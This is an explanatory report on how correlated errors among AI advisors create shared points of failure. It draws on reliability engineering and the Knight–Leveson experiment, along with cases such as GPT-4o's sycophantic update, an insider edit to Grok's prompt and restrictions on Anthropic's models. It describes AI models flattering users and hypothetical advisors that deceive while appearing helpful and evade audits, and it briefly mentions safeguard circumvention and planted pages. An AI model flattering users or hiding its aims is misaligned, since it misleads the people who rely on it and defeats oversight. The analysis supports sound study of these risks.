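# Institutional redundancy and contestability in societies that rely on AI advice

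## Why reliance on a few AI advisors creates a shared point of failure

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers, forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions that the system has no power to make itself. Examples include a chatbot that a patient asks about a drug and a model that sorts incoming threats for a police investigator. A society has two broad protections against bad advice. Redundancy means having more than one source of advice, so that the failure of one does not mislead everyone. Contestability means that affected people and institutions can in practice challenge advice, or a decision based on it, and get it changed.

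Redundancy and contestability predate AI. Patients seek second opinions, and litigants appeal. But human advisors are numerous and varied, whereas a handful of companies supply the leading AI models, and each company serves the same model to many customers at once. A flaw in the model, or manipulation by someone with access to it, can therefore mislead all those customers in the same direction at about the same time. Asking a second system does not always help, because both may have learnt from the same data or belong to the same owner. A shared failure occurs when several advisors fail at once through such a common cause. The value of a second advisor depends on its error correlation with the first, meaning how far the two err on the same questions and in the same direction.

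### The hope behind AI advice

Some of the interest in AI advisors comes from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. Many longtermists believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI make existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent collapse) unusually high. On this view, the risk should fall if humanity gets through this period, so good decisions are especially important until then, and good advice could help people make them.

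Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, applies this reasoning to the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. His argument requires that people trust their AI advisors, that the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that different advisors share enough of those methods for people to rely on one another's results. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, advisors everywhere would warn against it. Everyone would know that everyone else had received the same warning, and governments could act together. Goldhaber cautions that advisors may entrench what their users already believe, that nobody may be able to check whether the advice is wise, and that AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risk. Requiring shared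 methods also creates a risk, because a mistake in those methods would reach every government at once, and agreement among the advisors would no longer be much evidence that they were right.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, described how the COVID-19 pandemic might have gone with trusted AI advisors at every level of government.

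His version starts before the outbreak, when specialists already considered coronaviruses a likely source of the next pandemic. He puts the pandemic's damage at more than $10 trillion. Given that figure and the yearly chance of a pandemic, he thinks governments could sensibly have spent $100 billion a year on prevention, including surveillance networks that could detect a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials may have had reason to play down the news, because a panic could hurt their careers. An advisor trusted by both them and their superiors would have told them what the country needed, and told the leadership in Beijing how an uncontrolled outbreak might harm the party.

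In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept other laboratories from testing for COVID-19 while its own test failed. Shulman imagines an AI advisor credible enough that political leaders would have overruled the agency on its advice. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production in advance, should have had at least ten times its budget. He estimates that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. In his account, advisors would also have pointed out each regulatory delay and pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Once vaccines existed, even a chatbot built for conservatives would have told sceptical Republicans that anti-vaccine sentiment was killing their own voters.

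Wiblin raised several objections with Shulman. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run. People often distrust sources with excellent records. Politics is also partly a contest for power, so an opposition party might ask its own advisor how to slow down a vaccine. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so some knowledge of them is possible, and that leaders can act on good advice without first convincing everybody. He added that if even 5% of voters switched their votes based on sound advice about whom to blame, the effect on politicians would be enormous.

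These are reasonable replies, but the story is a thought experiment, and it takes for granted that the advisor is honest and right.

### Why advice can bind people who are free to refuse it

If the advisor in Shulman's story had been wrong about how the virus spread, the local official, the national leadership, the testing agency and the vaccine buyers would all have made the same mistake, and each would have found the others in agreement. Shulman also raises the question of trust. An official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a proposal that suits OpenAI cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is analysis or lobbying. Shulman expects leaders to want systems that their own allies have built or at least audited.

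Having a human make the final decision may not be enough to protect against bad AI advice, because of the same incentives that Shulman expects to make good advice effective. His local official follows the advisor partly because doing so "covers the rear end" of whoever follows it. His politician follows it because voters know what it recommended and will punish anyone who goes against it and turns out wrong. Both incentives work the same way when the advice is bad. An official who suspects an error must risk their career to act on that suspicion, while a colleague who goes along risks very little. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, but the incentives are familiar in any bureaucracy.

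The LessWrong post *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* argues that two people who disagree can each move towards the other, but a user who disagrees with a language model can hardly move the model. The user therefore does most of the adjusting, and also knows that the model has processed far more text than any person could read. Across millions of users, opinions drift towards one source, even though each user remains free to ignore it.

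Rules can make the problem worse by treating advice as harmless. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes one such change in the United States. The Biden administration required agencies to flag AI uses bearing on rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but the Trump administration narrowed the test to uses that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Most of the flagged uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next (175) kept a special label, which obliges an agency to report on testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies downgraded another 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The downgraded group includes systems that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis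 for a decision. Yet a system that determines which threats an agent reads first strongly influences what the agent does.

### How far people and governments already rely on it

ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That figure is now well over a year old, and it counts everyone, including people who only wanted help with tasks such as editing an email. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

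Brookings reports that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in the US government's official inventory in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Many of these are back-office tools, but others are more closely tied to decisions about people. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses in health and medical services, the Department of Justice listed 170 in law enforcement, and the Social Security Administration listed 17 in service delivery and benefits processing. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and they omitted some of the required risk management information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation.

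The inventory is limited because agencies report on themselves, the guidance has changed from year to year, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet in service. Outside contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses whose origin the agencies disclosed. A count of uses also doesn't show how many rely on the same underlying model, which would be the most useful number for assessing the risk of shared failure.

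### Five ways for advice to fail

Relying on a few advisors exposes a society to five different failures.

1. Shared error: the advisor is mistaken, nobody intended it, and everyone who relies on the advisor makes the same mistake.
2. Manipulation by whoever controls the system: the developer, its owner or an employee with the right access bends the answers to suit their own ends.
3. Tampering by outsiders: someone with no authority over the system alters it or steers its answers, for instance by breaking into the developer's servers or by planting false pages where the system will read them.
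4. Loss of access: the advice stops, because a supplier withdraws it, a government forbids it or the service breaks down.
5. Deliberate deception by the advisor itself: training has left the system with aims of its own, and it gives answers that serve them while appearing helpful.

A defence against one of these five kinds of failure may be useless against another. A contract with a second supplier protects well against loss of access, but it does little about an error that both suppliers' models make. Deliberate deception is the hardest of the five to document, and has left less clear evidence than the others, because users who don't notice they are being deceived have no reason to complain.

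### GPT-4o, April 2025: shared error

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

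OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users tend to like agreement, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update because of good results from its automated evaluations and a trial on a small share of users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

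OpenAI did not intend the update to make ChatGPT flatter its users, so this is a case of shared error rather than manipulation. The company caught the problem within days, but it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to leave a job or a marriage therefore had no notice that it had changed. The only warning before launch came from human testers, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable average results.

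### Grok, May 2025: manipulation from inside

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. For some hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted and the South African government denies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

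xAI described the modification as unauthorized. Still, it came from someone inside the company with the means to make it, so it belongs with manipulation by whoever controls the system and not with tampering by outsiders. It was also the second such episode in a few months. As Newsday (2025) reported, xAI had blamed an employee in February for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok in May with a photograph from a dog show and got the same South African material. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and had made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often. If she is right, the public found out because the work was clumsy. An instruction that coloured only the answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

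xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could check them. The second promise was soon in trouble. In July 2025 a faulty update exposed Grok for 16 hours to posts by users of the social network X, some of them extremist, and Grok mirrored them in its replies, as NDTV reported. This comes close to steering by outsiders, though no one has shown that the people who wrote the posts meant to influence Grok. xAI blamed part of the trouble on particular instructions to the system. The programmer Simon Willison looked for one of them in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. Willison put this down to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand, and urged the company to automate it.

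### Anthropic and the US government, 2026: loss of access

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had put its Claude models on the government's classified networks before any of its main rivals. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. In March, the Pentagon formalised the designation under two statutes and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

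The courts have since divided. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and one of the two designations (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. She wrote that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 27 August her court set that designation aside, ruling that the statute concerns sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, ruling that the second statute is broader and requires no bad motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government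 opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Pentagon staff who worked with Claude lost access because of their own government's decision, not a technical fault. The 180 days roughly indicate how long the Pentagon thought it needed to remove a single supplier. The government defended the ban by citing a different failure, manipulation by whoever controls the system. The majority of the judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim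 that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in service. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, which is true of almost any company that supplies and maintains an AI advisor.

A second interruption followed in June, for unrelated reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said that this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 30 June, and Mythos 5 only for American organisations that the government had approved. The order therefore cut off Americans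 as well, for more than two weeks. The models were only days old when it took effect, so few institutions can have come to depend on them, but the same order a year later would probably have done much more damage.

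## How much protection extra advisors give when their errors overlap

When Pentagon staff lost access to Claude, a second supplier would have spared them much of the trouble, even if its AI had made all the same mistakes. But a second advisor protects against wrong advice only when it is right and the usual one is wrong. Mathematicians, engineers and political scientists studied how much protection this gives long before AI advisors existed.

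### Condorcet's jury theorem

The optimistic case goes back to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In it, an odd number of voters choose by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, states the theorem's two conditions. The competence condition is that every voter has the same probability of voting correctly, which is above one half. The independence condition is that, given which answer is correct, whether one voter gets it right does not change the chances of any other. If both hold, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

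If voters make errors independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority vote among 101 is almost always wrong.

AI advisors are more likely to break the independence condition. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind people's opinions, including the evidence they all see. Two advisors who have no contact can still fail the condition if both have read the same misleading document.

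Suppose every advisor has learnt from the same body of text, which supports the right answer on 90% of questions and the wrong one on the other 10%. Each advisor follows the text 70% of the time and otherwise misreads it, independently of the others. One advisor is then right 66% of the time, a majority of three 73%, and a majority of 11 about 84%. Adding more advisors can't raise the figure above 90%, because even a very large majority only recovers the answer the text supports. Doing better requires an advisor that has learnt from something else.

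### The effective number of advisors

Governments often want a number from their advisors, such as next month's hospital admissions, and can average the answers they get. Let n advisors each give an estimate whose error has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of the average then has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

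With m fully independent advisors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisors:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Actual advisors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The bottom row is 1/ρ. Each advisor's error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The private parts differ between advisors, so they cancel out as the group grows. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The variance of the average therefore can't fall below ρσ², which is the variance that 1/ρ independent advisors would give. At ρ = 0.3, going from ten advisors to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent advisor,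 while keeping ten and lowering ρ to 0.1 adds more than two and a half.

The formula is exact for averages under these assumptions, but only a rough guide to majority votes. It also misses any bias present in every answer, because correlation describes only how errors rise and fall together from question to question. If five advisors all understate the risks of AI products by the same amount, their errors may show no correlation, but their average will understate the risks by that amount too. A low ρ on everyday questions does not guarantee a low ρ during an attack aimed at every advisor at once. The value of ρ among today's AI models has to be measured.

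### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers are often more interested in how frequently all the components fail at once. Their simplest tool, described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, from a manual for reliability software, divides a component's failures into those peculiar to it and those with a common cause. When the common cause occurs, all the components fail. β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause.

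If three advisors each fail on 5% of questions and β is 30%, the common cause makes all three fail together on 0.30 × 5% = 1.5% of questions. Each advisor also fails independently on another 3.5%, but all three of these failures coincide on only about 0.004% of questions, so the total remains about 1.5%. If all their failures were independent, the three would fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of questions, or 1/120 as often.

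A fourth advisor with the same weakness leaves the 1.5% where it was. Halving β halves it.

Extra advisors still help when their errors overlap, though less than they would if the errors were independent. A society that follows the majority of the three advisors goes wrong when at least two of them fail, which happens about 1.9% of the time with the common cause and 0.7% without it. A single advisor fails 5% of the time.

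Nuclear engineers have moved from the crude assumption that a common cause disables every component to finer models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants predominantly use two of these, the alpha factor and multiple Greek letter models. Both allow for causes that disable, say, only two components out of four. AI advisors need a similar model, since two of four advisors may share an owner, another two may share a cloud provider, and all four may have learnt from much the same web pages.

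### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have directly tested the assumption that errors are independent. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all N programs and uses the majority output. They hoped that people who worked apart would make different mistakes.

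Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes in radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, which differed between programs so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

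Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the cases. Two or more programs still failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a particular program from Irvine failed every one of those times too.

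Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes on tricky points. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

Voting still helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from these data that three programs deciding by majority vote failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been more than 600.

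According to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), Eckhardt and Lee showed that failures will coincide if some inputs are harder than others, which explains why isolation did not produce independence. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, θ² equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, so any variation in difficulty raises the rate of joint failure above what independence would predict. If programs fail on 1% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones, and a tenth of inputs are hard, the average failure rate is 5%. Two programs then fail together 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% under independence.

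This result is discouraging for societies that rely on AI advice. Even if two companies used different staff, data and computers, their models would still err together on questions that are hard for everyone.

### How defenders of N-version programming replied

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the task was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the researchers had not followed the discipline N-version programming requires. They also had their own study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

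In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults when it should have counted failures. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a lack of identical faults does not establish independence. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA experiment with similar methods, and with Kelly on the team, did test for it and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's 64-page specification had left the teams little room to differ because it fixed the algorithms and many intermediate values, whereas they had deliberately left the method out of their own specification.

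Knight and Leveson won the statistical argument, but they claimed less than people often say they did. Their result covered one small application, and they argued that calculations that assume versions fail independently overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method doesn't work.

Bishop makes the best case for using several programs. In the NASA experiment, the average group of three programs failed only four times less often than a single program, but in a later flight-control experiment with tighter control of specifications and testing, the average improvement was about 13 times. He also argues that the anti-missile task was close to a worst case. It combines many conditions with a logical OR, so a wrongly calculated condition affects the result only when all the others are false. The same inputs therefore expose faults in several programs at once, even when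 those faults are unrelated. In tests of a reactor-protection program, by contrast, some pairs of faults coincided less often than chance would predict, because one program could err only towards "1" and its partner only towards "0".

A faulty specification can produce the same error in every program written from it. Bishop reports a German reactor experiment in which specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. These faults are harder for programmers to catch than their own slips because the specification looks correct to all of them. Similarly, an official who puts one badly framed question to five AI advisors can receive five sound answers to the wrong question.

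### Requiring two approvals or accepting one

Besides having advisors vote or averaging their answers, an institution can require unanimity, or act as soon as any one advisor recommends it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares these two rules for organisations that accept or reject projects. In a "hierarchy", a project needs the approval of two reviewers in turn. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another.

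If two reviewers each approve a project with probability p, independently of each other, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), so it approves more good projects and more bad ones unless p is 0 or 1. The table below shows the results when each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The last two columns allow for overlap by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' verdicts on projects of the same quality.

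| Rule | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Good, with overlap | Bad, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | 72% | 12% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% | 88% | 28% |

When reviewers' errors overlap, both rules perform more like a single reviewer. Requiring two approvals still screens out bad plans, but it lets through three times as many bad plans as it would if the reviewers were independent.

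The better rule depends on the plans and the stakes. Suppose half of 100 plans are good, and a good plan gains 1 unit. If a bad plan loses 10 units, requiring both approvals yields a net gain of 12, while relying on one reviewer loses 60 and accepting either approval loses 132. If a good plan gains 3 units and a bad one loses only 1, accepting either approval is best, with a net gain of 126. Sah and Stiglitz conclude more generally that a better pool of projects strengthens the case for polyarchy. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to committees, which can choose how much agreement to require. A majority of three independent reviewers would approve 89.6% of the good plans and 10.4% of the bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts but takes three times as much reviewing.

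The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If two advisors each independently flag 80% of real dangers and 20% of harmless cases, a government that stops at any single warning catches 96% of the dangers and halts 36% of the harmless cases. One that waits for both catches only 64% and halts 4%. So a single warning is reason enough for a pause that does little harm, while a drastic, irreversible step is better left until both advisors agree. Nuclear plants are designed to act on a single warning. Each protection channel can trigger a safe shutdown without the agreement of the others, as Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky describe in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*.

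This works because a reactor has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Public policy often has no safe state. In a pandemic, for example, halting a vaccine also causes deaths. Adding more advisors also produces more false alarms. Ten independent advisors of this quality would raise at least one objection to 89% of harmless plans, and officials would soon stop listening.

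Manipulation also changes how much protection extra advisors give. If every advisor must approve a plan, someone who wants to push a bad one through must corrupt all of them, but someone who wants to block a good one needs to corrupt only one. If one approval is enough, the reverse is true.

### Landau's case for overlap and Sagan's case against it

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that a modest amount of duplication in government, which administrative reformers have usually treated as waste, can greatly increase reliability. He used the engineers' calculation that if one office fails once in a hundred cases, two offices that fail independently will both fail once in ten thousand. Removing every duplicate would remove this protection against mistakes. Landau pointed out that the American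 constitution is full of such overlap, with two legislative chambers, state and federal governments, and courts that can overrule both.

Landau's argument assumes that errors are independent, and the protection he calculated shrinks when they overlap, as it did for Knight and Leveson. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, went further and argued that adding a backup can make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan set out three ways extra guards could backfire.

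1. Common-mode error. An added part can itself cause the whole system to fail. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the thieves. If one guard in a hundred is, a force of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one.
2. Social shirking. People take less care when they believe that somebody else is watching.
3. Overcompensation. People who feel safer take greater risks, and may use up more safety than the extra part provided.

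In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. This is modest evidence, since a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it operates in real institutions.

All three have plausible counterparts among AI advisors. Another supplier gives intruders another set of servers to attack and lets another company see the government's questions. Shirking is probably the most likely of the three. Suppose a single advisor is wrong 5% of the time and an official catches half of its errors, so wrong advice gets through 2.5% of the time. The office then buys a second advisor, and the official stops checking whenever the two agree. If 30% of failures have a common cause, the two advisors are wrong together about 1.6% of the time, and the office is still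 better off. If 60% do, they are wrong together about 3% of the time, and the office would have done better to keep one advisor and an attentive official.

Overcompensation is harder to quantify. For example, a ministry that would never let one model decide the order in which investigators read threats might let three models decide it when they agree.

### One well-checked advisor

If overlapping errors remove most of the gain from extra advisors, it may be better to choose one and spend the whole checking budget on it. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha analyzed this choice for software teams with limited time and money. He concluded that building one reliable program is almost always better than building three that vote.

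A simplified calculation shows when splitting a fixed checking budget among three advisors is worse than spending it all on one. Suppose an advisor's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent checking it. If one advisor with the whole budget fails at a rate of λ, three that share it equally each fail at a rate of 3λ. If their failures are independent, a majority fails at a rate of roughly 27λ², which is lower than λ only when λ is below about 4%. If a fraction β of each advisor's failures comes from a cause that makes all three fail together, a majority fails at a rate of at least 3βλ. On these assumptions, splitting the budget is therefore worse whenever β is more than one third, however good the advisors are.

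The calculation depends heavily on its assumption about effort. If the tenth month of checking finds far fewer faults than the first, as most testers would expect, dividing the budget reduces each program's reliability by less than the calculation implies. Littlewood and colleagues discuss a similar argument by Hatton, who held in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality would outperform one state-of-the-art program. They found conflicting evidence on whether voting helps more when the programs are more reliable. When they removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's 27, the advantage of voting fluctuated but generally grew. In the NASA data, voting helped most under the conditions where programs were least reliable, cutting failures by a factor of up to 64, compared with only two to five where they were most reliable. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern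 will hold, so a buyer who wants to know whether diversity is worth its price has to measure how dependent the programs' failures are on one another.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. This argument is often cited against N-version programming, because nobody can verify at those rates that the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli apply it to single programs as well. Spending all the money on one advisor therefore still would not let an auditor certify that the advisor will never make a catastrophic mistake.

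Costs have also shifted since Sha wrote. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to produce many versions of the same one. But if one language model writes all of them, its habits become a new common cause of errors. Extra AI advice is similarly cheap, since a ministry can subscribe to three models for a small fraction of what it cost to build any of them. Careful checking remains expensive, so the budget argument applies more to audits than to subscriptions.

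Sha's own design uses a different kind of redundancy. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on his, describes pairing a complex system that performs well with a simple fallback that engineers can verify thoroughly. A safety check switches to the fallback when the complex system misbehaves. A hospital could apply the idea by letting a language model suggest a dose and rejecting it if it exceeds the maximum in a short, fixed table. The table contains very little medical knowledge, but it shares almost none of the model's weaknesses.

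### When each side is right

The case for relying on one well-checked advisor is strongest where checkers know what a wrong answer looks like and can test for it, and where the available alternatives would mostly fail on the same questions. Dose calculations and benefit rules written into law meet both conditions. In these cases, a second, similar model adds expense and perhaps complacency, and the money is better spent on testing.

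The case for advisors whose errors don't overlap is stronger when nobody knows what to test for. Running more of the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o update would not have exposed its sycophancy, but a differently trained model that did not flatter users might have. Bishop describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty, and much of the advice governments want, on pandemics, wars or AI itself, involves this kind of uncertainty.

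A single advisor, however well checked, also offers almost no protection against two of the five failures. It can disappear overnight, and whoever controls it can change it after the audit. A second advisor under different ownership guards well against both, even if its ordinary errors overlap heavily with those of the first. Extra advisors reduce shared error only up to a limit set by how much their errors overlap. An attacker who wants to fool everyone has to tamper with several advisors, but one who needs to compromise only one has more targets. Protection against deliberate deception by the advisor is the least certain, because similar training could leave several models with similar aims, and a model that hides its aims could also pass a very thorough audit. Beyond subscription fees, using several advisors requires someone to investigate when they disagree and to keep checking when they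 agree.

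## How similar the errors of today's AI systems are

Since 2025 several teams have measured how much errors overlap among large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They mostly agree that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but disagree about how much of the overlap remains after accounting for questions that are hard for everybody. The size of that remaining overlap affects whether consulting a different model would help.

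### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. If two models that both answered a question wrongly had picked among those options at random, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. A leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Random choice there would produce the same wrong answer about 13% of the time, but the average was 42%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did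 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, so they can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of advisors. They do indicate how often a second opinion would fail to reveal a problem when both models are wrong. If a ministry consults two models and investigates only when they disagree, on questions like HELM's it would get no warning in 60% of those cases.

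Two Meta models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is easy to explain because one was apparently built on an earlier version of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the exam. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who paid for both to compare their answers would have learnt almost nothing.

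More accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they both err. On HELM, a regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the corresponding rise is only about five percentage points.

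Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of the key is wrong. Those questions would make up about 5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% of the errors of a model that scores 90%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, which they call CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so if they were independent but just as accurate:

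κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of zero means that accuracy alone explains how often two models agree. For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a low-probability choice counts for less than a high-probability one.

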